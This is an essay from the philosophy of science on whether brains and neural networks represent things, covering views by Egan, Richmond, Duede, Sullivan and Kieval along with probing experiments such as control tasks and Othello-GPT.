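Poldrack treats representations as something researchers discover, but the philosopher Frances Egan thinks researchers contribute part of the content. Suppose a brain has to guide a hand at (10, 5) to a cup at (30, 15), measured in centimetres. The hand has to move by (20, 10). On Egan's account, the scientific theory proper describes a mechanism that subtracts one pair of numbers from another. The claim that the numbers represent the positions of a hand and a cup is a gloss, which scientists add to explain how the subtraction helps someone pick up a cup. In a different creature, the same mechanism might subtract quantities unrelated to hands or cups, and it would still compute the same function.

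Egan told Middlebrooks in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025) that neuroscientists add the gloss for a practical reason. They want to explain achievements, such as grasping a coffee cup without knocking it over, and a description of causes alone doesn't identify what counts as an achievement. The gloss also picks out the part of a long causal chain that matters for the explanation. When a frog catches a fly, light reaches its eye and many cells fire, but saying that one of its states represents a fly draws attention to what the frog's behaviour achieves.

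In the same discussion, the philosopher Edouard Machery objected that judging accuracy is more central to neuroscience than Egan allows. Some models of perception assume that the brain uses its evidence nearly as well as possible, and researchers who use these models judge the accuracy of individual steps as well as the final behaviour. Egan agreed that neuroscientists assess how well a process works, but distinguished this from asking whether a state is true or false of something.

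A more general objection is a dilemma. If content is only a convenient way of talking, Egan seems to agree with those who deny that the brain represents anything. If it is more than that, a suitable definition of representation should be able to include it, and the separate gloss is unnecessary. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, calls this the most stubborn objection to views of Egan's kind. Egan's best defence is that a useful description differs from an arbitrary one. The mechanism does help the hand reach the cup, and a gloss that mentioned Madagascar would not explain how.

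Egan extends the view to ordinary beliefs, which creates a conflict with Callender and Cohen, who say that models represent because people's thoughts do. If thoughts have content only because someone finds it useful to describe them that way, then the describer's own thoughts need a describer too, and nothing provides the basic representation that Callender and Cohen need. Egan may not need such a foundation, since a description can be useful whether or not a further fact lies behind it. But anyone who wants to combine the two views has to exempt at least some thoughts from Egan's view.

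On Egan's view, GraphCast's calculations belong to the theory and the cyclones to the gloss. MacMillan and Ouellette found that increasing pattern 3243 strengthened the forecast storm, and that would be true even if nobody said the pattern represented anything. If a pattern might mean either "there is a cyclone here" or "there will be a cyclone here", researchers would choose the gloss that better explained how the network makes good forecasts, without having to assume that the network contained a further fact about which was correct.

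### Using the weather as a model of the network

Richmond shares much of Egan's outlook but thinks philosophers should stop trying to define neural representation. Philosophers usually assume that when neuroscientists explain behaviour by mentioning representations, the explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and they then try to say what that property is. Richmond proposes asking instead what talk of representations helps scientists do.

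Describing a system as representing something lets scientists use the structure of one thing to understand another. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach could treat its electrical states as 1s and 0s, and then use logic as a model of its circuits. Researchers did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with gears that calculated the positions of the Sun and Moon. They describe a pin that moves in a slot as representing the uneven motion of the Moon, which lets them use what they know about the Moon to understand the gears. Likewise, neuroscientists who say that a brain area represents faces are using the relation between visible features and faces to model what the area does.

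On Richmond's account, a claim about inner representation is itself scientific modelling. The vehicle is something in the world, such as the Moon, and the target is the brain or machine that scientists are trying to understand.

Richmond treats errors as departures from the model. When someone sees a face in an electrical socket, neuroscientists can call this a misrepresentation and set it aside, as a mineralogist sets aside an imperfect crystal, or they can study it if it reveals something about how the brain recognises faces. Richmond doesn't think they need to settle whether the brain has wrongly represented a face or correctly represented something that looks like one.

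Critics may reply that this makes representation too easy to find. Two mouse brains work in much the same way, so a neuroscientist could use one as a model of the other, but neither represents the other. Richmond agrees, and says the account would be hopeless as a definition of representation. But it is meant to explain why representational explanations succeed, which doesn't require a definition. An ecologist can truthfully say that there are fewer fish because there are fewer trees, even though biologists have no agreed definition of "fish" or "tree".

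This is convincing for much of neuroscience, where researchers mostly argue about which model of a brain area is best. It is less convincing when the question is whether the animal itself is mistaken. A frog that snaps at inedible specks will starve, whatever scientists find it useful to say about its brain. Richmond can explain the starvation by citing what the frog snaps at and what would feed it, neither of which depends on scientists. Shea would add that the frog has misrepresented the specks, and that this is also a fact about the frog. They disagree about whether citing misrepresentation explains anything that the causal facts don't.

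Richmond's account fits research on networks well. When MacMillan and Ouellette compared GraphCast's hidden states with maps of real cyclones, they were using cyclones to model the network. On Richmond's view, "cyclone" and "rotating air" are rival models of pattern 3243, and researchers could test them on rotating air that is not part of a cyclone.

The account also explains the mistake in interpreting ElemNet. Jha and colleagues used the periodic table as a model of the network's first layer. To learn chemistry, they would have needed to use the layer as a model of the elements and to have separate evidence that it was a good model.

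### What researchers mean by the word

Egan and Richmond both rely on claims about how scientists use the word "representation". Favela and Machery (2023) collected evidence on this with a survey, reported in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They advertised the survey online and sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and 736 people completed it. They excluded some respondents, such as those who gave the same answer throughout, and analysed the answers of the remaining neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

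Each person read four short accounts of experiments in which scientists recorded the brain's response to pictures of things such as faces and houses. After each account, they rated six descriptions of the brain's activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three implied that the activity stood for something (it represented the picture, was about it or identified it). Two were purely causal (the brain responded to the picture or processed it). The sixth was that the activity carried information about the picture.

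| What the account described | Result for "represents" among neuroscientists and psychologists |
|---|---|
| Activity in a single neuron, or in a whole brain area | No clear difference |
| An area that responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; neuroscientists showed no clear difference |
| A correlation alone, or also a role in a wider brain network | No clear difference |
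| An area for faces that once responded to a house | Both groups were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

In the first of these studies, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the picture, and their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the picture, processed it or carried information about it. Yet when asked whether cognition involves representations, a very large majority said yes. Favela and Machery call this widespread commitment "mainstream representationalism". Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, finds the label odd because it is unclear what using the word "representation" commits someone to theoretically.

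Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise, and that many researchers don't distinguish representations from natural signs. Smoke is a natural sign of fire, for example, but it can't misrepresent a fire. This imprecision may hinder research. Some areas of the brain that control movement become active when people think about certain concepts, and researchers disagree about whether this activity is part of how the brain represents the concepts or only a side effect. Favela and Machery doubt that researchers can settle this question without a clearer idea of what a representation is.

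One remedy would be to reform the concept of representation by specifying how a representation must depend on its target and how the brain must use it. Another would be to drop the concept, as chemists dropped phlogiston, a substance they once thought burning things released. Neuroscientists could instead use the causal and mathematical descriptions they already have. Favela and Machery didn't choose between these remedies in 2023. In *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* (2024), they judged that neither was likely to succeed and suggested studying how scientists manage with imprecise concepts. Biologists in different fields use "gene" loosely, for instance, which may help them talk to one another. Favela still told Middlebrooks that he would prefer to get rid of the word "representation" altogether.

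The survey is better evidence that researchers hesitate than that they are confused. A researcher with a clear concept of representation might hesitate to say that a brain area represents faces, because a correlation between its activity and faces doesn't show that the brain uses the activity. But if this were the usual reason, learning that the area had a role in a wider network should have made people more willing to say that it represented faces. The survey found no sign of this, which supports Favela and Machery, although a researcher who accepted a theory like Shea's might want to know more about the area's role before saying that it represented faces. The result on misrepresentation is weaker evidence, because a single response to a house could be a random fluctuation.

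Several replies accept the findings but dispute what follows from them. Richmond's 2023 commentary argues that a concept can be useful in science without cleanly dividing brain activity into representations and everything else. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think the ambiguity is unavoidable for now, because neuroscientists don't yet know what a good explanation of memory or perception will look like. But they don't accept every use of the concept. Pressing on a closed eye can produce spots of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say these cells represent light and not pressure, because only the response to light contributes to seeing.

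The neuroscientist John Krakauer disagrees much more strongly. He thinks encouraging imprecision is a "sad fate" for such an important concept. He told Middlebrooks that mental representations are real, and that anyone who doubted it should spend a week on a neurology ward, where patients have lost some of the abilities that depend on these representations. But he also thinks neuroscientists should not call a correlation between a cell's activity and a stimulus a representation, because the correlation does nothing to explain those abilities. They rarely use the word for reflexes in the spinal cord, yet they use it for the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, apparently because the tasks they study there involve thinking.

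The survey provides little evidence about AI research, since Favela and Machery left computer scientists out when recruiting. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI differs from those in cognitive science and the philosophy of science. The differences concern what content representations have, whether they can misrepresent, and how they are used. If Poth and Schuster are right, an engineer who says that GraphCast's hidden states represent the weather may be claiming neither that people can learn about the weather from those states nor that the states stand for the weather within the network.

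The philosopher Rosa Cao told Middlebrooks that different fields should be free to keep their own uses of the word "representation." Cao thinks the harm comes from switching between these uses and then pretending to have an explanation. An engineer can therefore call any hidden state a representation, as long as nobody takes the name as evidence that the network uses that state to stand for something.

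## Does a network used in science represent what it predicts?

AlphaFold2, a network built at Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) reports that in a 2020 contest AlphaFold2 matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements for two-thirds of the test proteins. Boge also quotes a staff member of Foldit, a computer game about protein folding, who said that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

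An engineer can learn about a liner by towing a model of its hull because the model represents the liner. Philosophers disagree about whether AlphaFold2 represents proteins in the same way or is only a device that gives the right answers about them. This question would arise even if none of the network's hidden states stood for anything within the network.

### Weights without meanings

Boge doubts that networks are scientific representations in the way traditional models are, because researchers don't use a network's weights to represent anything about the system they study. In the usual equation for a mass bouncing on a spring, one symbol stands for the position, another for the damping and a third for the frequency. A chemist can use the same equation for a concentration that rises and falls, but has to reinterpret the symbols. Researchers who use a network decide only what its inputs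 and outputs stand for.

A very small network illustrates the difference. Many staircases have a switch at the bottom and another at the top, and the light is on when exactly one of them is up. Let a be 1 if the bottom switch is up and 0 if it is down, and let b do the same for the top switch. This network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and predicts whether the light is on:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

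h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

light = h₁ − 2h₂

If both switches are up, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the result is 0, which means the light is off. The network is right in all four possible cases, but an electrician who opened up the wall would find nothing for the −2 to stand for. Another network is equally accurate:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

light = h₁ + h₂

Two wires run between the switches. Current reaches the bulb through one wire when only the bottom switch is up, and through the other when only the top switch is up. So each hidden unit in this network corresponds to a wire. Nobody could tell from the predictions alone which network had produced them.

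In a network with millions of weights, researchers usually don't know whether any of its parts correspond to parts of the target. Boge allows that the function as a whole might still represent something about the target, but considers this "a rather limited sense" of representing.

Elay Shech and Michael Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, distinguish failures of representation from failures of empirical connection. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, gives an example of the first without the second. A network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate, but only because of how hospitals were already treating these patients. Researchers also wanted to use the network to plan treatment, but it was no good for that because it represented the risk under existing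 treatment, and they needed to know the risk without it. They would have had this problem even if every weight had had a clear meaning.

Shech and Tamir think that analysing a network's hidden layers can improve understanding of the target. According to Sullivan, they take that target to be the relationships among features in the data. By that standard, the pneumonia network got its target right. Sullivan objects that scientists usually study relationships in data to learn about something else.

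### What the inputs and outputs establish

Duede thinks it is easy to show that networks represent. Scientists take the numbers in the input and output layers to denote states of a particular system, such as people's heights and weights, so the network has a real target. By this argument, both small networks represent the staircase light.

How much detail a network represents is a harder question. Duede places models on a spectrum by how many of their parts stand for something about the target. A regression, such as the agronomist's equation for wheat, is near one end because nearly all of its parts do. A lattice gas, which models a fluid as moving in steps around a grid, is near the other end. Someone who interpreted the grid as literally as the regression might conclude that water can move in only a few fixed directions.

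Duede calls networks highly idealised models, similar to the lattice gas. Some philosophers class the lattice gas as a "minimal model", an extreme kind of idealised model. Networks probably aren't minimal models, because a minimal model applies to a broad class of systems, while a network tends to fail on data unlike its training data.

"Idealised" is an awkward word for this because it implies that we know which parts of the model are false. The physicists who designed the lattice gas chose its distortions and can list them. Nobody chose GraphCast's weights or knows what each one means, so nobody can say which of them distort the atmosphere and which describe it correctly. The claim in the 2025 revision, that networks represent mostly as wholes, fits the evidence better.

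### Eagles and orchards

Engineers often say that each layer of a network builds more abstract representations out of simpler ones in the layer before. If these were representations in the sense that matters for scientific models, a network would represent its target in much more detail than a lattice gas does. Duede considers three reasons for believing that they are.

One argument that a network represents what it predicts is that networks resemble brains. Early cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and later cells to combinations of edges. Networks that classify images also have layers, so perhaps they work the same way. Duede compares this to arguing that aeroplanes can fly because birds also have wings. In the visual cortex, roughly ten times as much information flows backwards as forwards, but in the networks Duede discusses it flows only forwards.

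Another reason is that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer, seem to show what the network has learned. A map that highlights an eagle's beak, eyes and white head may suggest that the network put the eagle together from its parts, but it doesn't show what the network does with those parts, and units that stay inactive may matter just as much as active ones. The map could also highlight the blurry background that is common in wildlife photographs. Duede cites a study which found that image classifiers often draw strong evidence for an answer from regions where people can see nothing relevant.

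The last reason is that each layer computes a function of the layer before it, so the whole network is a composition of functions. Duede replies that composing functions is not the same as composing meanings, so even if each layer represents the previous one, it doesn't follow that any layer represents the world. A photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, not the orchard. Some information about the orchard may survive in the photograph, but networks can mislabel altered pictures, for example by labeling a panda a gibbon, which suggests that they don't preserve information reliably.

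The orchard example is less decisive than it looks, because someone could find out how many trees the orchard had by counting them in the photograph, if the painter had been accurate. On theories that give users a central role, the photograph would then represent the orchard. So the number of steps between a layer and the world doesn't prevent the layer from representing the world. But scientists don't normally use the hidden layers to learn about the world this way.

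### Meanings spread over the whole network

Perhaps the meanings are there but hard to find because they are spread over many units. On one version of this idea, each unit stands for a broad category, and several active units together stand for whatever belongs to all their categories. Units for red things, small things and fruit might together stand for a cherry. Duede replies that this assumes what it is supposed to show, that the units have meanings.

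On a stronger version, every weight helps to represent everything. Duede compares this to a Fourier transform, which can rewrite a sound as a sum of pure tones. Changing the sound at one moment changes the whole set of tones. If a network is like this, we have no reason to expect any single unit to have its own meaning. Adding one training example, or just retraining the network, would change what every unit contributes.

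*Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes a weather forecaster made up of 32 networks that researchers trained with several sets of random seeds. Networks trained this way can make similar forecasts with different weights, so a particular weight is unlikely to stand for a particular feature of the atmosphere.

Defenders can point out that the brain also spreads its contents over many cells, yet few people doubt that it has contents. Duede replies that we know about these contents mainly because people can express them, not because anyone has read them off the cells. This reply is less convincing for rats, because a rat can't tell anyone where it is, but neuroscientists can work out its position from its place cells.

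These replies remove some general reasons for thinking that networks have meaningful parts, but they don't show that any particular network lacks them. The cyclone pattern in GraphCast is spread over many units, and MacMillan and Ouellette found it by examining the network rather than by arguing from how networks work in general.

### A key for the melanoma classifier

Sullivan thinks a network can represent its target even if most of its parts have no meaning, as long as there is a suitable key. She argues that networks function in similar ways to toy models such as Schelling's chequerboard, though networks are far more complicated. Scientists use both to study real phenomena, and both distort those phenomena heavily. For example, a simple kind of network treats its inputs as independent, even when researchers know they aren't.

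Sullivan's main example is a network from 2017 that reportedly identified melanoma, a skin cancer, better than dermatologists. It takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so the engineers shrank the larger photographs to fit. Sullivan reads Tamir and Shech as suggesting that such changes can make a network represent its target less well, because they make the data less similar to the target. Sullivan replies by comparing the small pictures to Nguyen's colour-inverted portrait of Obama. Someone who knows how the engineers resized the photographs can still draw conclusions about moles from the small pictures.

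The comparison is not exact, because inverting the colours a second time restores the portrait, while a mark lost when a photograph of several million pixels shrank to 89,401 can't be recovered. Read with its key, the resized picture therefore supports fewer conclusions than the original photograph did, though those conclusions may all be true. A bigger limitation is that this key applies only to the picture that goes into the network, so it doesn't help anyone interpret what the network has learned.

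Sullivan proposes two steps for this. An interpretability method first identifies the features of the picture that contributed most to the answer. A key then turns this result into a claim about skin, such as that certain differences in pigmentation indicate a susceptibility to melanoma. As with Schelling's board, a definite fact about the model becomes a weaker claim about the world. Sullivan's reply to Boge is that this can work even if the individual weights are meaningless.

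The second step is difficult in practice. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes how researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford audited melanoma classifiers. They altered pictures of skin to make the classifiers predict that a mole was benign or malignant, then looked at what had changed. When the classifiers had made mistakes, the factors behind their answers included the mole's pigmentation and the presence of hair.

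A dermatologist might treat the pigmentation as relevant and dismiss the hair as an accident of the photographs, but then the dermatologist's own knowledge determines which of the network's features are informative about melanoma. If the key includes only features that dermatologists already accept, nobody can learn a new sign of melanoma from it.

Sullivan admits that the right key may be unknown, and has a second proposal for those who don't accept the first. Scientists can leave open whether a network represents its target and ask instead whether its idealisations prevent them from understanding the target. Even a network that passes this test may provide only a how-possibly explanation, which other research has to confirm. Sullivan does not give a full account of when idealisations fail, leaving that for later work.

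### "M says that P"

Kieval objects that Sullivan's keys play no part in how scientists normally use networks. An ecologist who uses the Lotka-Volterra equations says what each part stands for and reasons from the parts to conclusions about predators and prey. People who use a network usually run it and accept the answer. Kieval writes this inference as "M says that P. Therefore, C." For example, if GraphCast predicts a storm off Florida on Friday, forecasters conclude that there will be one.

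Kieval argues that this practice lacks Characterisation, the interpretation of the model's parts, which is one of the five entitlements that Khalifa, Millson and Risjord require for scientific representation. The choice of data and input variables can secure Measurement, and choices about data processing and the network's design can secure Relevance. Running the network is a simple case of Derivation. In Kieval's view, probes and interventions don't provide Characterisation, because they are meant to explain what the network does. For example, finding that GraphCast uses information about cyclones doesn't necessarily give a meteorologist a new way to reason about them.

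Networks can be used in more complex ways than Kieval's formula suggests. A forecaster could raise the humidity in GraphCast's input, run the model again and compare the two forecasts. The forecaster would then be reasoning about a situation that never occurred, and would need to interpret only the inputs and outputs. The conclusion may be unreliable if the altered weather is unlike anything in the training data, but many traditional models can also be unreliable outside their usual range.

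Requiring Characterisation would mean that many of the most successful tools in science represent nothing. Under Suárez's theory, any inference from one thing to another might be enough, which would make scientific representation almost trivial. Kieval finds neither option satisfying and looks for a substitute for Characterisation in how engineers design a network before they train it.

AlphaFold2 is the main example. A protein exists in ordinary space, so the distances between any three of its amino acids, A, B and C, must obey the triangle inequality. The distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. AlphaFold2's designers built this constraint into the calculations the network uses to estimate distances.

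Kieval calls this indirect characterisation. The designers don't know what the individual weights mean, but they use their knowledge of proteins to limit what the network can learn. This gives them some reason to believe that its hidden states follow the real structure of proteins. There is less reason to believe this of a generic network, which on Kieval's view doesn't function as a scientific representation. ElemNet probably wouldn't count as one either, because its designers built in so little chemistry.

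The triangle inequality is a weak constraint, since it applies to any three objects. It rules out impossible shapes without favouring the ones that proteins take. AlphaFold2's design also draws on more specific knowledge, and Boge mentions the evolutionary history of proteins and the physical forces on molecules. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each pair of amino acids, so biologists know which pair a given set concerns. This gives them some idea of a hidden state's target but leaves open its content, or what the numbers represent about that pair.

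It is also unclear whether good design makes a network represent what it predicts or only gives scientists a reason to trust it. Suppose a generic network and AlphaFold2 made the same prediction for every protein. It would be strange to say that only AlphaFold2 represented proteins. Kieval could reply that on a deflationary theory, representation depends on which inferences scientists are justified in making, and that they have a better justification for relying on AlphaFold2. But scientists could also justify relying on the generic network by testing it on enough proteins.

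### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

Many philosophers argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel argue that if this "no miracles" argument works for theories, a similar argument shows that successful networks such as AlphaFold2 probably represent their targets accurately. They don't claim that the original argument works.

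The argument depends on how many networks succeed overall. Suppose that 90% of the networks that represent their targets accurately make successful predictions, but only 10% of the others do. If 300 of 1,000 networks succeed, then 250 must represent their targets accurately, because 225 of those and 75 of the other 750 would succeed. A successful network would then have a 75% chance (225/300) of being accurate. If only 140 networks succeeded, just 50 would be accurate, and the chance would fall to about 32% (45/140).

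The 10% figure is the hardest to defend. The pneumonia network predicted deaths well but misrepresented the risk that mattered for treatment. An image classifier can also score well by relying on blurry backgrounds, as long as the test pictures have them too. Such shortcuts are more likely to fail on unfamiliar cases, so success on those cases is better evidence that a network represents what it predicts. ElemNet's test on compounds of titanium and oxygen used unfamiliar cases.

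We can infer little about a network's parts from its predictions, even if they are all correct. Both staircase networks are right in every case, but only one has hidden units that correspond to the wires.

Rowbottom and colleagues also have to explain how a network can represent anything without people to interpret it. They appeal to theories of mental representation, including Shea's, and argue that networks could represent the way brains do. Their conclusion is therefore about inner representation, not the relation that Duede, Sullivan and Kieval disagree about. A network could have accurate inner representations that no scientist knew how to use.

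They also say that their explanation of AlphaFold2's success would hold even if the network had come into existence without any training. This doesn't fit Shea's theory, because such a network, like Swampman, would at first have no history to give its states content.

A later paper, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), defends a weaker conclusion, that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were about something. In the paper's example, something in GraphCast could match the behaviour of cyclones and help to produce good forecasts without being about cyclones. This avoids the problem with the missing history, and the paper adds that even people who reject the traditional no miracles argument's conclusion about theories can accept quasi-representations. But the paper no longer tries to show that the network represents anything.

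### What interpretable parts are for

The main disagreement is about whether a model can represent its target if people can't interpret the model's parts. It can if representing only means having a target and being right or wrong about it. Both staircase networks have the light as their target, and either would misrepresent it if the bulb had burnt out. Boge and Duede have similar views on this, since Boge allows that a whole network may represent in a limited sense and Duede claims little more.

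Interpretable parts matter more if a theory of representation is supposed to explain how people learn from models. Suppose a mouse bites through the wire that carries the current when only the bottom switch is up. An electrician with the second network can set the matching hidden unit to zero and correctly predict that the light will come on only when the top switch is up and the bottom one is down. If the electrician sets h₁ to zero in the first network, the network outputs −2 when both switches are up, which doesn't correspond to the light being either on or off.

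Similarly, a towing-tank engineer who knew only the model hull's total resistance, and not how much of it was friction, couldn't have scaled the total up correctly.

So a network can represent its target as a whole without having interpretable parts, but people can't use it to reason about the target's parts unless they can interpret some of the network's parts. This makes representation a matter of degree, and two models that make the same predictions can differ in how much people can infer from them.

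Experiments can test some of the claims in this dispute, though they can't decide whether the term "scientific representation" should cover AlphaFold2. To test Kieval's claim, researchers could compare a generic network with one that has theory-based constraints, choosing two that predict familiar cases equally well and testing them on unfamiliar ones. If both predicted those equally well too, there would be much less reason to say that only the constrained network represents its target. Researchers have begun to study how such constraints affect networks that predict planetary orbits.

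Sullivan's proposal needs a different test. Researchers would have to write down the key before they knew which claims about moles were true, then check those claims on new patients. If the key led dermatologists to a sign of melanoma they hadn't known about, that would be good evidence that the classifier represents melanoma in Sullivan's sense.

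## When does a hidden state represent something for the network itself?

The two staircase networks always give the same output for the light but compute it differently. A simpler pair shows how a researcher can find a quantity inside a network that the network doesn't use. Both networks take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and output their sum. Network A's hidden states are x₁ and x₂, which it adds. Network B's hidden states are s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, and it outputs only s.

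For the input (3, 1), B's hidden states are s = 4 and d = 2. A probe trained to recover x₁ from these states will learn the formula (s + d)/2, which gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 here and is correct for every other input. If a researcher then sets d to 0, the probe gives (4 + 0)/2 = 2, but B still outputs 4 because its output doesn't depend on d. People who use B as a model of addition therefore have the same model as before. In A, by contrast, setting the hidden state for x₂ to 0 changes the output from 4 to 3.

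The Brains Blog's *Mallory* puts the point generally: a medium can vary in more ways than any operation on it is sensitive to.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of representation, which help explain what went wrong with the probe. At level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At level 3, the state must affect what the system does.

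Format matters because information can be present but hard to extract. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes much more processing. In later visual areas, a weighted sum of the cells' activity is enough to identify it. Processing can't add information about the object, but it can make the information more usable. How usable it is also depends on who or what is decoding it. An encrypted file, for example, is readable only with the key.

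B's hidden states represent x₁ at the first two levels. They carry information about x₁, that information is relevant to the sum, and a weighted sum recovers it. But d fails at level 3. It could still be useful to an engineer who wanted B to subtract as well as add, since changing a few output weights would be enough. Baker and colleagues don't treat level 3 as better for every purpose. Level 2 is enough for some work, and one of their examples is reusing a network for a new task.

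What a state represents for the network itself is a level 3 question, and the evidence often does not reach that level. Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference. Some said they thought about representation at a stricter level than they published at, and nobody said the reverse.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar ideas into experiments on language models. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of hidden states represents a property:

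- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a hidden state can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt these criteria as their account of representation in networks. Harding more cautiously calls them building blocks for a theory.

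A probe that succeeds on new inputs establishes Information. To test Use, a researcher changes a hidden state so that probes predict the property with less certainty, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay the same. If the network uses the property, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model switches to "was", the change has probably disturbed something to do with tense.

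To illustrate Misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could alter the relevant hidden state until the probes classified the word as a noun. If BERT then became more likely to accept the sentence, the original state had misrepresented the word.

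Holding other properties fixed is difficult because the result can depend on which ones are chosen. In B, raising the probe's reading of x₁ by 1 while holding x₂ fixed means changing (s, d) from (4, 2) to (5, 3), and the output rises to 5. Raising it by 1 while holding the sum fixed means changing (s, d) to (4, 4), and the output stays at 4. The first result suggests that B uses x₁, and the second suggests that it uses only the sum. Harding accepts that nobody can control for every property, and proposes controlling for those that appear in some plausible explanation of what the network does.

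### Fitting a probe and checking it

To fit a probe, researchers run a network on many inputs, record its hidden states and label each one with the property of interest, such as whether a word is a noun. They set some of these examples aside and train the probe on the rest, adjusting the probe's weights but not the network's to bring its predictions closer to the labels. They then test the probe on the examples they set aside.

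A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the hidden state. A non-linear probe has its own hidden layer and can compute more, which makes its success harder to interpret. If the hidden states preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from them, whatever the network itself does.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, using the hidden states of a language model called ELMo. As a check, they built a control task by giving each distinct word one of the labels at random and keeping it for every occurrence of that word. Since the random labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can succeed on the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. A probe's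 selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it was also very good at memorising random labels, so its extra accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

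That explanation also exposes a weakness in the method, since it means that accuracy on the control task depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the probe alone determines control accuracy. It found 74.48% accuracy on a control task with a method that its other tests rated least able to learn a task by itself.

Researchers now often design controls to test for a particular shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will help it recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control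 probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in its main analysis did better than their controls.

High selectivity is only evidence for level 2, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says it indicates that a hidden state genuinely encodes the property. The probe for x₁ in network B would be highly selective, because it has two weights and couldn't memorise random labels for thousands of inputs, but it would still rely on d.

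### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to show that a network uses the information a probe finds in it involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 followed by D3, and the model's only task was to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. In another run, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it.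 The model's predictions were still illegal just 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised the games.

The list of moves determines where every disc is, so it would be unsurprising for the hidden states to carry information about the board. The more important questions are how accessible that information is and whether the model uses it. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained copy of the model. Non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% for the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had a non-linear representation of the board.

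Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough when they labelled discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of black and white. The best linear probe was then right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black and white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so working out its colour means combining ownership with whose turn it is, which only a non-linear probe can do. It seems that Li and colleagues' non-linear probe was computing part of the answer itself.

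Both teams then tested whether the model uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states in small steps until the probe's output for one disc changed colour. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights for a label such as "mine" to the hidden state. The teams compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included.

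| Change to the board | Average errors without the intervention | Li and colleagues' method | Nanda and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove one disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

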